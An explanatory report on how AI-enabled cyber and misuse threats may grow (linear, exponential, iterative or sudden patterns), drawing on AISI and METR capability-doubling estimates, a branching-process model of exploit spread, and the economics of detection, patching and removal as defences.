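# How AI-Enabled Threats Grow, and What Each Growth Pattern Implies for Defence

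## What it means for a threat to grow

An AI-enabled threat is deliberate harm that people could do with the help of AI systems. A criminal group might use a language model to write convincing emails in a language none of its members speaks, or to look for flaws in a company's software. A terrorist might ask a model for help growing a pathogen. Before today's chatbots existed, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to let more people carry out attacks, let them repeat attacks faster and make more targets worth attacking.

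Analysts disagree about how AI-enabled threats will grow as the technology improves. The simplest assumption is a steady rise in proportion to attackers' effort, but some analysts expect threats to double at regular intervals. Others expect growth to come from attackers' repeated trial and correction, and a third group expects a long quiet period and then a jump. The pattern matters to anyone who pays for defences. A hospital that hires one more security specialist each year may keep up with a threat that rises by a fixed amount, but it will fall behind one that keeps doubling.

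### Capability, uplift, attacks and harm

When people say a threat is growing, they may mean that any of four quantities is increasing. Capability is what a model can do, measured for instance by how many hacking exercises it solves or how long a task it can finish (its time horizon). Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with non-AI tools alone. The other two quantities are the number of attacks people launch and the harm those attacks do.

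A rise in one of these is weak evidence of a rise in the next. A model might explain a well-known piece of malware flawlessly and give almost no uplift to a criminal who can already buy that malware online. A model that would give a great deal of uplift may have safeguards that most criminals cannot get past. Spam filters may catch a large increase in fraudulent emails. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) accordingly lists a system's raw capability separately from who can reach it, how easily users can modify it, how it spreads and what safeguards surround it.

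*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) represents differences in access as a multiplier on harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. It falls below 1 if the developer vets its users, and it can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The paper's values are illustrative guesses, but the structure shows how the same capability can lead to quite different amounts of harm depending on access.

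Confusion over what it means for a threat to grow extends to companies' safety policies. As Anterola and colleagues point out, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines its "High" level of cyber risk by what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 instead uses a threshold based on whether the model gives attackers enough uplift to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's without either company having made a mistake.

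### The four factors of harm

Harm itself breaks down further. For any type of attack, over one year:

**yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success**

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used these four factors to build nine models of cyberattacks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes the approach as one of the field's few foundations. The equation is true by definition as long as each term is an average over the same set of attacks, so it cannot be tested. It is useful because people who apply it have to state which term they expect AI to change.

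Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes and $2 million of harm. Doubling any one factor doubles the total, as does a 19% rise in all four. Someone watching only one factor could easily dismiss a rise of that size as noise. The chance of success cannot exceed 100%, so raising it can multiply harm by at most 50 in this example, whereas the number of attempts has no such limit.

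AI can change each factor in a different way. Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a fraudulent message to one victim, used to require skilled labour, so criminals had to choose between a few good messages and many poor ones. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to ease that trade-off, which would raise the number of actors, the attempts each can make and the chance of success together. Damage per success can rise for reasons on the victim's side. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes how operators who share models and data can pass a local failure on to one another, until the damage is out of proportion to the first disturbance.

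A serious intrusion is a chain of steps, and it succeeds only if every step works. If there are ten steps and each works 80% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the intrusion succeeds about 11% of the time. If each step works 90% of the time, that rises to about 35%. But if one step works only 1% of the time, the intrusion succeeds only 1% of the time even if the other nine steps always work.

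Murray and colleagues estimated these factors for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found that no single factor drove the uplift. Attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any scenario, partly because the estimators expected a greater risk of detection by the police and a shortage of infrastructure. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, which is a fair description because nine human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and a language model playing five invented experts supplied the rest. Where both gave estimates, the humans expected far larger increases in harm, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The study supports treating the factors separately but gives little guidance on the size of any of them.

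The factors can also offset each other. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models defences in layers and concludes that relatively small additions to them may hold against exponential increases in the number of independent attackers. If each layer stops nine in ten attempts regardless of the others, one extra layer cancels a tenfold rise in attempts. This calculation assumes that attackers are independent, and it would fail if they shared a trick that passes every layer.

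Security analysts often use a coarser formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which "threat" covers the attackers' intentions as well as their means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adopts this formula and warns that AI may affect all three terms at once.

Defenders' gains from AI enter the same equation. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or withstand attack. A shift towards offence raises the chance of success or the damage per success, and a shift towards defence lowers them. The idea goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used it in 1978 to think about when states go to war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) shows that people have since used the term to mean many things, including what each side spends, how much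 damage attackers do and how much inconvenience defenders put up with. In land war, by an old rule of thumb, an invader needs about three times as many troops as the defender. Many writers assume that the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace, though there is no consensus. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that no single answer could cover so varied a field. The balance is also hard to judge because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, software that detects vulnerabilities can help both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them.

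### Four patterns of growth

Each pattern below can describe harm as a whole or any one of its factors. H is the level at time t, and H0 is the level at the start.

In linear growth the threat rises by about the same amount, b, in each period:

H = H0 + bt

One would expect this where labour is the limit and each new recruit to a criminal group adds about as much as the last.

In exponential growth the threat is multiplied by about the same factor in each period. The usual way to express the pace is the doubling time, d:

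H = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Iterative growth comes from rounds of designing, testing and revising. An attacker tries something, sees where it failed, changes it and tries again. If c is the length of one test cycle and g the proportional gain from each cycle, then

H = H0 × (1 + g)^(t/c)

While the gain per cycle (g) and the cycle length (c) hold steady, iterative growth is exponential, with a doubling time of c × ln 2 / ln(1 + g). A gain of 10% per monthly cycle doubles the threat about every 7.3 months. But iterative growth depends on what is learned in each cycle, so it slows when the cycles get longer and flattens when each one yields less learning than the one before.

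In discontinuous growth, the threat rises far more in one step than expected from its earlier trend. In the simplest version, the threat stays at a constant level H0 until some date T, which nobody knows in advance, and stays at a much higher level H1 from then on.

Take an invented threat that starts at 100 attacks a year. The table shows the yearly rate of attacks that each pattern would produce.

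| Pattern | Assumption | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 more attacks each year | 150 | 250 |
| Exponential | Doubling every year | 200 | 800 |
| Iterative, monthly cycles | 10% gain per cycle | 314 | 3,091 |
| Iterative, six-monthly cycles | 10% gain per cycle | 121 | 177 |
| Discontinuous | Jump to 2,000 in month 30 | 100 | 2,000 |

The case that looks safest after one year is the second worst after three. The two iterative rows differ only in how long attackers wait for the result of each test, yet one reaches 3,091 attacks and the other 177. Shrinking gains matter as much as this delay. If the monthly gain starts at 10% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the last (9%, then 8.1%, and so on), attacks reach 200 after one year, the same as in the exponential case. They then rise only to 259 after three years and never exceed about 265.

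The ranking in the table depends on the invented numbers, so it does not show that iteration is the most dangerous pattern. If the doubling time were six months instead of twelve, the exponential case would reach 6,400 and rank first. The figures also measure attacks, and harm would follow the same curves only if the chance of success and the damage per successful attack stayed constant.

### Why a short record settles so little

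Suppose defenders know only the first row's early history, in which attacks rise from 100 to 150 a year over twelve months. A straight line that adds 50 attacks each year fits these figures, and so does an exponential curve that doubles about every 20 months. Halfway through the year, the line is at 125 and the curve at 122. That gap is too small to detect, because a count of about 120 independent attacks varies by about 11 through chance alone. By the end of the third year, the line reaches 250 and the curve 338, but by then the defenders have already spent their budget based on one forecast or the other.

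Iterative growth with a steady gain of 3.4% a month fits the same two points equally well, and it will match the exponential curve for as long as the gain holds. Counting attacks can never distinguish the two patterns. To do that, someone would have to observe the attackers' cycles and check whether growth slows when the cycles do. Jumps are even harder to rule out. If the chance of a jump were 9.5% every month, thirty months would still pass without one about one time in twenty, so two and a half uneventful years rule out only fairly high monthly risks.

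Real records are much worse than these invented ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. Ransom payments vary widely from one year to the next. Criminals also change their methods partway through the series. The Cl0p ransomware group, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. Murray and colleagues also found so little data on damage traceable to AI that they could hardly check their models against events.

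Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI's complaint centre recorded in 2024 as a lower bound. The top of the confidence interval is ten times the bottom, so harm that started at the bottom could double every year for about forty months and still fall within it. A series compiled in the same way each year would measure growth more reliably, since many of its errors would repeat and cancel out of the trend.

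### Patterns in combination

All four formulas are simplifications, and a writer who stresses one may still accept the others. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, rely on at least two in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*. Their case for iteration concerns problems whose answers are cheap to check, such as the search for new code-breaking algorithms. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars, while a team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for one long shot. Their case for jumps is protein folding. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, it would have reached the level of the AI system AlphaFold only in the 2070s. Both examples concern capability, not attacks that anyone has carried out.

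The growth pattern an analyst favours also affects what they watch for. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that people who focus on rare, spectacular events, such as an AI system breaking into a fully patched network on its own, may overlook gradual improvements in ordinary techniques that shift the offence-defence balance just as much.

A single threat may well show several patterns in turn. Suppose a new model lets fraudsters work in a dozen languages they could not use before, and the number of active groups jumps within weeks. The groups then refine their scripts, and their success rate rises by a few per cent with each campaign. Eventually they run short of people willing to move the stolen money, and after that their takings grow only as fast as they can recruit more.

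## The view that threats multiply at a steady rate

Two mechanisms could make AI-enabled threats grow exponentially. AI models' abilities might keep doubling, so that attackers can do more each year with the same effort. Or attacks might lead to more attacks, as when one gang's success with a software flaw draws other gangs to it. Researchers have measured the doubling of abilities, mostly on software and hacking tasks, but the case that attacks multiply themselves is still largely mathematical.

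### Measuring a time horizon

Most claims about doubling rest on time horizons, a measure that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

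The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Attackers can often retry after a failure, but with these results retrying helps only on the mixed third, so five attempts would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

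The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the same idea to hacking. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models had to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained test systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It measured horizons at the 80% success rate and stopped each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

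The token limit keeps results comparable across models, but it understates what they can do. When AISI removes the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. In separate tests on simulated company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would probably have helped. It later gave models large token budgets on hacking, software, mathematics and healthcare tasks, and again found that fixed limits hide some of their ability. According to AISI, raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A doubling time measured at one limit may therefore not apply to an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

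### How fast horizons have doubled

In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. By February 2026 its estimated doubling time for the 80% horizon had fallen to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models that AISI tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even this faster trend. AISI had published no newer cyber doubling time by late November 2026.

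Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, reached a similar figure using METR's method and help from ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. It used the 50% success rate and a budget of two million tokens, so its numbers are unlikely to match AISI's exactly. Both organisations found that progress had sped up.

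METR's software series covers a broader set of skills. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days (about 6.4 months). AISI fitted METR's data from late 2024 onwards at the 80% success rate and got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR did not try an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a ceiling from these data, but it also means that the exponential's good fit so far is no evidence against one.

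By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the measure to work well, and METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

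Hacking probably falls at least partly on the favourable side of that divide. An attacker who tries an exploit usually finds out at once whether it worked, and a developer can train a model on the same signal. The attacker gets much slower and vaguer feedback on decisions about which company to attack, or estimates of how much it would pay to get its files back.

Two other findings from November 2026 cast doubt on whether the rate is steady, and they point in opposite directions. The first comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration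 to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which could keep shortening the doubling time. Before publication, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

The writer Ramez Naam disputes such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing them with data that OpenAI released about its own research work. He finds that the horizon on those real tasks, at the 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two findings are compatible, because METR's figure for Anthropic comes from tasks that are easy to check and Naam's comes from messier work. METR has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks. For a defender, which finding is more relevant depends on which kind of task a given attack resembles.

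### The price of delay

Suppose a government department specifies a new security system today and needs 24 months to buy and install it. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would double about five times in that period, to about 34 times its starting length. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about nine hours.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
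|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| AISI's reading of METR's software data | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | 53 times |

The doubling time is in the exponent of the growth formula, so small errors in it cause large errors in the forecast. AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months gives a 28-fold to 58-fold increase over two years. A department that planned in November 2025 for an eightfold increase would have had to revise that to 34-fold three months later. If the department could install its system three months sooner, in 21 months, the increase would be 22-fold instead of 34-fold.

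Harm also depends on the tasks that stand between an attacker and the victim, so none of these figures measures how much harm has multiplied. Imagine an intrusion whose hardest step would take an expert four hours. Three doublings of the horizon, from 15 minutes to two hours, might make no difference to it, and a fourth might make the whole attack possible. A fraud that needs only ten-minute tasks would gain nothing from any of the four. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities translate against defended systems in the real world. The 34-fold figure does show how out of date a two-year-old assumption about the attacker's tools could be.

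### Attacks that attract more attacks

Threats could grow exponentially even if AI models stopped improving. A criminal with a working exploit may sell it or publish it, and the buyers may do the same. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model this process for individual software flaws. Attackers accumulate on each flaw until the defender finds and patches it. They call the model a queue of branching processes. The queue is the defender's list of flaws waiting for a patch, and a branching process is a population whose members produce new members.

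The number of attackers working on a flaw changes for three reasons. New attackers discover it independently, at a rate L. Each attacker already there draws in others at a certain rate. Each also leaves at a certain rate, after exploiting the flaw once. Let k be recruitment minus departure, per attacker. Then the expected number of attackers, n, grows at the rate L + kn, and if it starts from zero

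n(t) = (L/k)(e^(kt) − 1)

If recruitment balances departure, k is zero and the formula reduces to n(t) = Lt. Growth is linear because only independent arrivals add to the total. If departure exceeds recruitment, k is negative and the number levels off. The table uses L = 0.4 and treats the model's arbitrary unit of time as a day.

| Days since the flaw appeared | k = −0.15 | k = 0 | k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
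| 5 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4 | 9 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 8 | 51 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 16 | 1,073 |

After five days the linear and exponential cases differ by one attacker. After twenty days the linear case has 8 attackers and the exponential case has about 51. In this model linear and exponential growth are the same process with a different value of k, so which one describes a threat depends on whether existing attackers bring in new ones faster than attackers leave.

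### When the expected number of exploits has no limit

How many times attackers exploit a flaw depends on how long it stays open. The defender first has to discover the flaw, which then waits for a patch. The length of that wait depends on the team's spare capacity. If a team can patch one flaw a day and 0.8 new ones arrive each day, its spare capacity is 0.2 flaws a day. A flaw then takes five days on average to get through the queue, although the repair takes one day.

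Cosandal and colleagues show that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if k is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. If r is the slower of those two rates, the number of exploits on a flaw that stays open for t days grows roughly as e^(kt), while the share of flaws that stay open that long shrinks roughly as e^(−rt). The contribution of these flaws to the average is the product, which changes roughly as e^((k−r)t). When k is smaller than r, this shrinks with time, and long-lived flaws are too rare to add much to the average. When k is larger, flaws add more to the average the longer they last, so the average is infinite.

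Each flaw would still suffer a finite number of exploits in that case, but the average per flaw in a defender's records would keep climbing as the records got longer, because sooner or later a flaw would stay open longer than any before it. A team that judged its safety by a typical flaw would miss this rise.

In the paper's baseline example, recruitment is 0.40 and departure is 0.25, so k is 0.15. The discovery rate is 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20. Both exceed k, and the expected number of exploits is 34 per flaw. Even so, much of that average comes from flaws that stay open unusually long. The mean lifetime of a flaw is nine days, and by the paper's formula a flaw open for exactly nine days would have only about seven exploits.

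The baseline recruitment of 0.40 is also close to 0.45, where the expected number becomes unbounded. Raising recruitment by a tenth, to 0.44, increases the expected number from 34 to about 223.

Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI doubles the strength of both sides. It doubles independent arrivals and recruitment for attackers, and the speed of discovery and patching for defenders.

| Rate | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
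|---|---|---|
| Attackers' net growth, k | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded |

Effective patching rises sixfold because the team works twice as fast while new flaws arrive at the same rate. Attackers' net growth rises almost fourfold because recruitment doubles while departure stays at 0.25. Discovery only doubles, so attackers' net growth overtakes it. To get back to a finite number, the defender would have to discover flaws more than 2.2 times as fast as in the baseline.

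Equal gains on both sides can destroy a defender's security, but whether they do depends heavily on which steps AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues hold two rates fixed to isolate the effect of the others: the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave, and the rate at which new flaws appear. AI agents that exploit flaws faster would presumably raise the first. If it doubled too, k would be 0.30 and the same formula would give about seven exploits per flaw, far fewer than in the baseline. If new flaws also appeared twice as often, every process in the model would run at double speed, and the formula would again give 34 exploits per flaw, but for twice as many flaws.

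### How far to trust the branching model

Several assumptions make the model more pessimistic than reality. It has an unlimited supply of attackers, whereas real growth must slow as criminals with the right skills run out. The defender patches flaws strictly in order of discovery, while a competent team would patch heavily attacked flaws first. That change alone would remove many of the long-lived, heavily exploited cases that drive the average to infinity.

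Other assumptions make the defender's position look better than it is. The model assumes that a finished patch protects everyone at once, but many organisations take weeks to install one. It also assumes that the defender's work does not affect the growth of the attacker population, so it leaves out attackers who learn of a flaw from the announcement of its patch. Finally, it assumes that attackers exploit a flaw once and then leave. In the baseline, faster exploitation therefore lowers the expected number of exploits, because attackers leave before they have recruited many others, but this odd result should not reassure defenders.

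Cosandal and colleagues' formulas closely matched simulations of at least a million flaws. The simulations share the formulas' assumptions, so they test the algebra but not whether those assumptions describe attackers accurately. The paper also mentions a real campaign from 2026, in which someone used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. The first successful intrusion came in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. This is good evidence of speed, but the campaign involved one attacker with many agents and gives no estimate of k, the rate at which attackers recruit other attackers, which is the evidence that the case for this kind of exponential growth most needs.

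The same paper also models fading interest, with each attacker's power to attract others declining from the moment someone first discovers the flaw, perhaps because the easy victims have gone. The number of attackers rises for a while and then falls, so total exploits stay finite even if nobody ever patches the flaw. If there is one attacker at the start, each attacker initially attracts 0.5 others a day, attackers leave at a rate of 0.25 a day, and the power to attract fades by about 10% a day, the expected number of attackers peaks at just over two after a week and falls to about 0.5 after twenty days. Without the fading it would be 148 by then. In their first two weeks or so, the records of many flaws could fit either version, although fast patching is urgent only if interest doesn't fade and is otherwise merely useful.

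### Defences against a multiplying threat

Anyone who accepts the exponential view should act early, because the same measure achieves less later. In the baseline example, attackers will have exploited a flaw about 72 times if the defender closes it on day 20, but about nine times if the defender closes it on day 10. Closing the flaw in half the time prevents 88% of the exploits, compared with 75% if the departure rate were the same but there were no net recruitment (k = 0).

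If a threat doubles every 4.7 months, it returns to its previous level 4.7 months after a one-time measure halves it. After a measure that stops nine attacks in ten, it returns to that level in less than 16 months. Defenders who rely on such measures need to keep adding new ones.

Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect. Cutting recruitment in the baseline from 0.40 to 0.25 would bring k to zero and reduce the expected number of exploits from 34 to about six, even if the defender worked no faster. Closing markets where criminals trade exploits might do this, as might keeping technical details private until most users have installed the patch. An individual organisation has much less influence over the other source of exponential growth, the doubling of models' abilities. Lengthening that doubling time from 4.7 months to 8 would cut the two-year multiple from 34 to 8, but only developers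 and governments could do that.

Money is better spent on whichever is slower, discovery or patching. Cosandal and colleagues prove that if a fixed budget has to cover both, and a unit of speed costs the same in each, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. In the baseline, patching is slower. Increasing patching capacity by 20% doubles the effective patching rate and reduces the expected number of exploits from 34 to nine. Doubling the speed of discovery reduces it only to about 16, and attackers still need a net growth rate of only 0.20 to make the number unbounded. A company that buys an AI tool to find flaws, without adding people or tools to fix them, may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

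### Removing a weakness outright

Patching closes one flaw at a time, but a defender can sometimes remove what makes a whole class of attacks possible, for instance by deleting a powerful software tool that nobody needs or withdrawing a password that opens too many systems. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that such removal becomes more valuable the faster attackers improve. They work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, and they describe all their numbers as illustrative.

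The argument compares the costs of detection and removal over time. It assumes that attackers' capability grows at a rate g and that the defender discounts future costs at a rate r. Detection has to keep pace with the attackers, so its yearly cost also grows at g. If it costs c in the first year, all future payments are worth c/(r − g) today, provided that g is below r. Removal is a one-time cost that does not depend on g.

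Hardening, such as tightening permissions or adding checks, lies between the two. It makes an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each unit of hardening cuts the danger by the same proportion, so a defender facing exponential growth can keep the danger constant by adding the same amount of hardening each year. This steady effort isn't enough, however, because more capable attackers also open up new weaknesses, and the work of closing those grows along with their capability.

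The table gives the present value of each policy when r is 10% a year. The removal and detection figures use Nagaraj and Lee's example. The hardening figures apply their formula with a price of 0.5 per unit and attackers who open 0.5 units of new weakness a year for each unit of capability. The hardening figures leave out the cost of the hardening in place at the start.

| Attackers' growth per year | Removal | Hardening | Detection |
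|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 9% | 2 | 25.5 | 50 |

At zero growth, removal is only slightly cheaper than hardening, but at 9% growth it costs less than a tenth as much. If attackers opened no new weaknesses, hardening would cost 0.45 even at 9% growth, far less than removal. Removal's advantage therefore depends on attackers continuing to find new ways in, which is a reasonable description of cybercrime but may fit other threats less well.

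These growth rates are tiny compared with AISI's measurements. A doubling every 4.7 months is a continuous growth rate of about 177% a year, far above any normal discount rate, so under the formula the cost of detection that keeps up for ever is infinite. Keeping up for two years would cost about nine times as much as detection against attackers who never improved. However, a time horizon is not the same as attacking power in Nagaraj and Lee's model. The model also assumes that each unit of detection always costs the same. If AI makes detection cheaper as quickly as it makes attackers stronger, most of the increase in cost disappears.

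Nagaraj and Lee also warn against reading their cost comparison as a reason to stop monitoring. In their model, detection limits harm that the victim can reverse, such as a fraudulent payment that the bank recovers, while removal deals with harm that nobody can undo. So neither can replace the other, even if it becomes cheaper. If attackers improve so fast that no affordable amount of detection can keep up, Nagaraj and Lee advise the defender to accept that it cannot contain the reversible harm and to spend what it has on preventing irreversible harm.

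Prevention might also slow attackers down. In another part of the model, attackers choose how much to invest in their own capability, and they invest less when hardening has reduced the likely reward. Hardening that would halve the harm from an attacker whose capability is fixed then cuts the harm to a quarter. This seems plausible for a criminal group that builds its own tools, but less so for one that rents a commercial model, because the developer will keep improving the model whether or not crime is profitable.

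The main weakness of the argument for removal is that Nagaraj and Lee define removal as complete and permanent. In a real organisation, someone may restore the deleted tool a year later because a colleague needs it, or attackers may reach the same result by another route. Many dangerous functions are also too useful to give up. A bank can deny its AI agents the authority to release large transfers without confirmation through a separate channel, and no improvement in attackers' models will restore that authority. But the bank cannot stop making payments, so it will have to keep spending money on detection for the remaining transfers.

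## The view that threats improve through repeated design and testing

On the iterative view, a threat's growth rate depends on how quickly and cheaply attackers can test an idea, learn from the result and try again. Forecasters who extend a doubling curve take that rate as given. An attacker with last year's model can still improve every week if they can tell from each week's failures what to change.

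AI helps most where results are easy to check. A model can produce a thousand guesses in minutes, but they are of little use until someone knows which are right. Trying to log in shows whether a password is correct, but finding out whether a new enzyme works better than the old one takes laboratory work.

### The price of an attempt

Generous and colleagues compare what mathematicians and AI agents would cost in the search for a faster way to factorise large numbers. They imagine six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year. That idea would cost $1.44 million in salaries and would still be a long shot. The AI agents would generate a thousand candidates in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

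All these figures are the authors' estimates, and they give no source for the cost of the machine search. But the gap is so wide that large errors would not close it. At $300 per thousand, each candidate costs 30 cents, so the agents would be better value than the mathematicians even if each candidate were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's one idea.

Generous and colleagues also count the design of explosive charges and the detection of undersea vehicles as easy to check, but these problems fit that description less well, because a design that works in a simulation may fail in a physical test. Factorisation is also harder to check than it looks. Multiplying the factors confirms an answer at once, but a method that is fast on small numbers may be far too slow on the large ones that protect real messages.

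Some evidence of criminals' actual costs appeared in October 2026. *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who left almost all the work to AI agents. Snorre Fagerland, the security researcher who watched the campaign, estimated that it had used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per successful break-in. That is roughly $4 per site attempted, with a success rate of about 8%. However, the $50 covers only the break-in. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and one victim said that the breached site held only product support information.

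When attempts are cheap, attackers can fail often and still profit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled labour used to protect small or unusual targets, because a tailored attack on them was not worth the effort. An attacker profits when the chance of success multiplied by the value of a success exceeds the cost of an attempt. At $4 an attempt and an 8% chance of success, an attack is profitable on average if a break-in is worth more than $50.

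### When a thousand attempts are worth fewer

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% after n = 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. If the formula holds, an attacker whose ideas almost never work can still be nearly sure of success by trying enough of them.

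Repeated attempts help less when they are correlated. Candidates from one model may all rest on the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's whole approach is a dead end, and that otherwise each candidate has a 0.2% chance of working. The average chance per candidate is still 0.1%, but a thousand candidates give a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% if they were independent. Adding more candidates can't raise that chance above 50%. GPT-5's repeated failures on some of METR's tasks fit this pattern.

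False positives also make the attacker pay to confirm candidates that don't work. If one candidate in a thousand works and a quick test wrongly passes 1% of the useless ones, the test will pass about ten useless candidates along with the working one. If confirming each of these 11 costs $10,000, the attacker pays about $110,000, hundreds of times what it cost to generate the whole thousand.

Expensive checks remove the advantage. At $1,000 per check, testing a thousand candidates costs $1 million, the same as the mathematicians' one idea.

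An automated laboratory in Sweden has run into all three problems in legitimate research on yeast. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that the system generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, and the researchers selected only those on five amino acids for testing. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026), a Russian account of the same study, adds that the robots grew each culture for about 20 hours and repeated each test on ten cultures. One proposed experiment duplicated an earlier one. In some tests with formic acid, a control substance had at least as strong an effect as the amino acid, so the researchers did not count those results as confirmation, as they might have without the control.

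### The slowest stage

Speeding up part of a cycle helps less than one might expect. Let f be the share of the cycle's time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. The whole cycle then runs faster by

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

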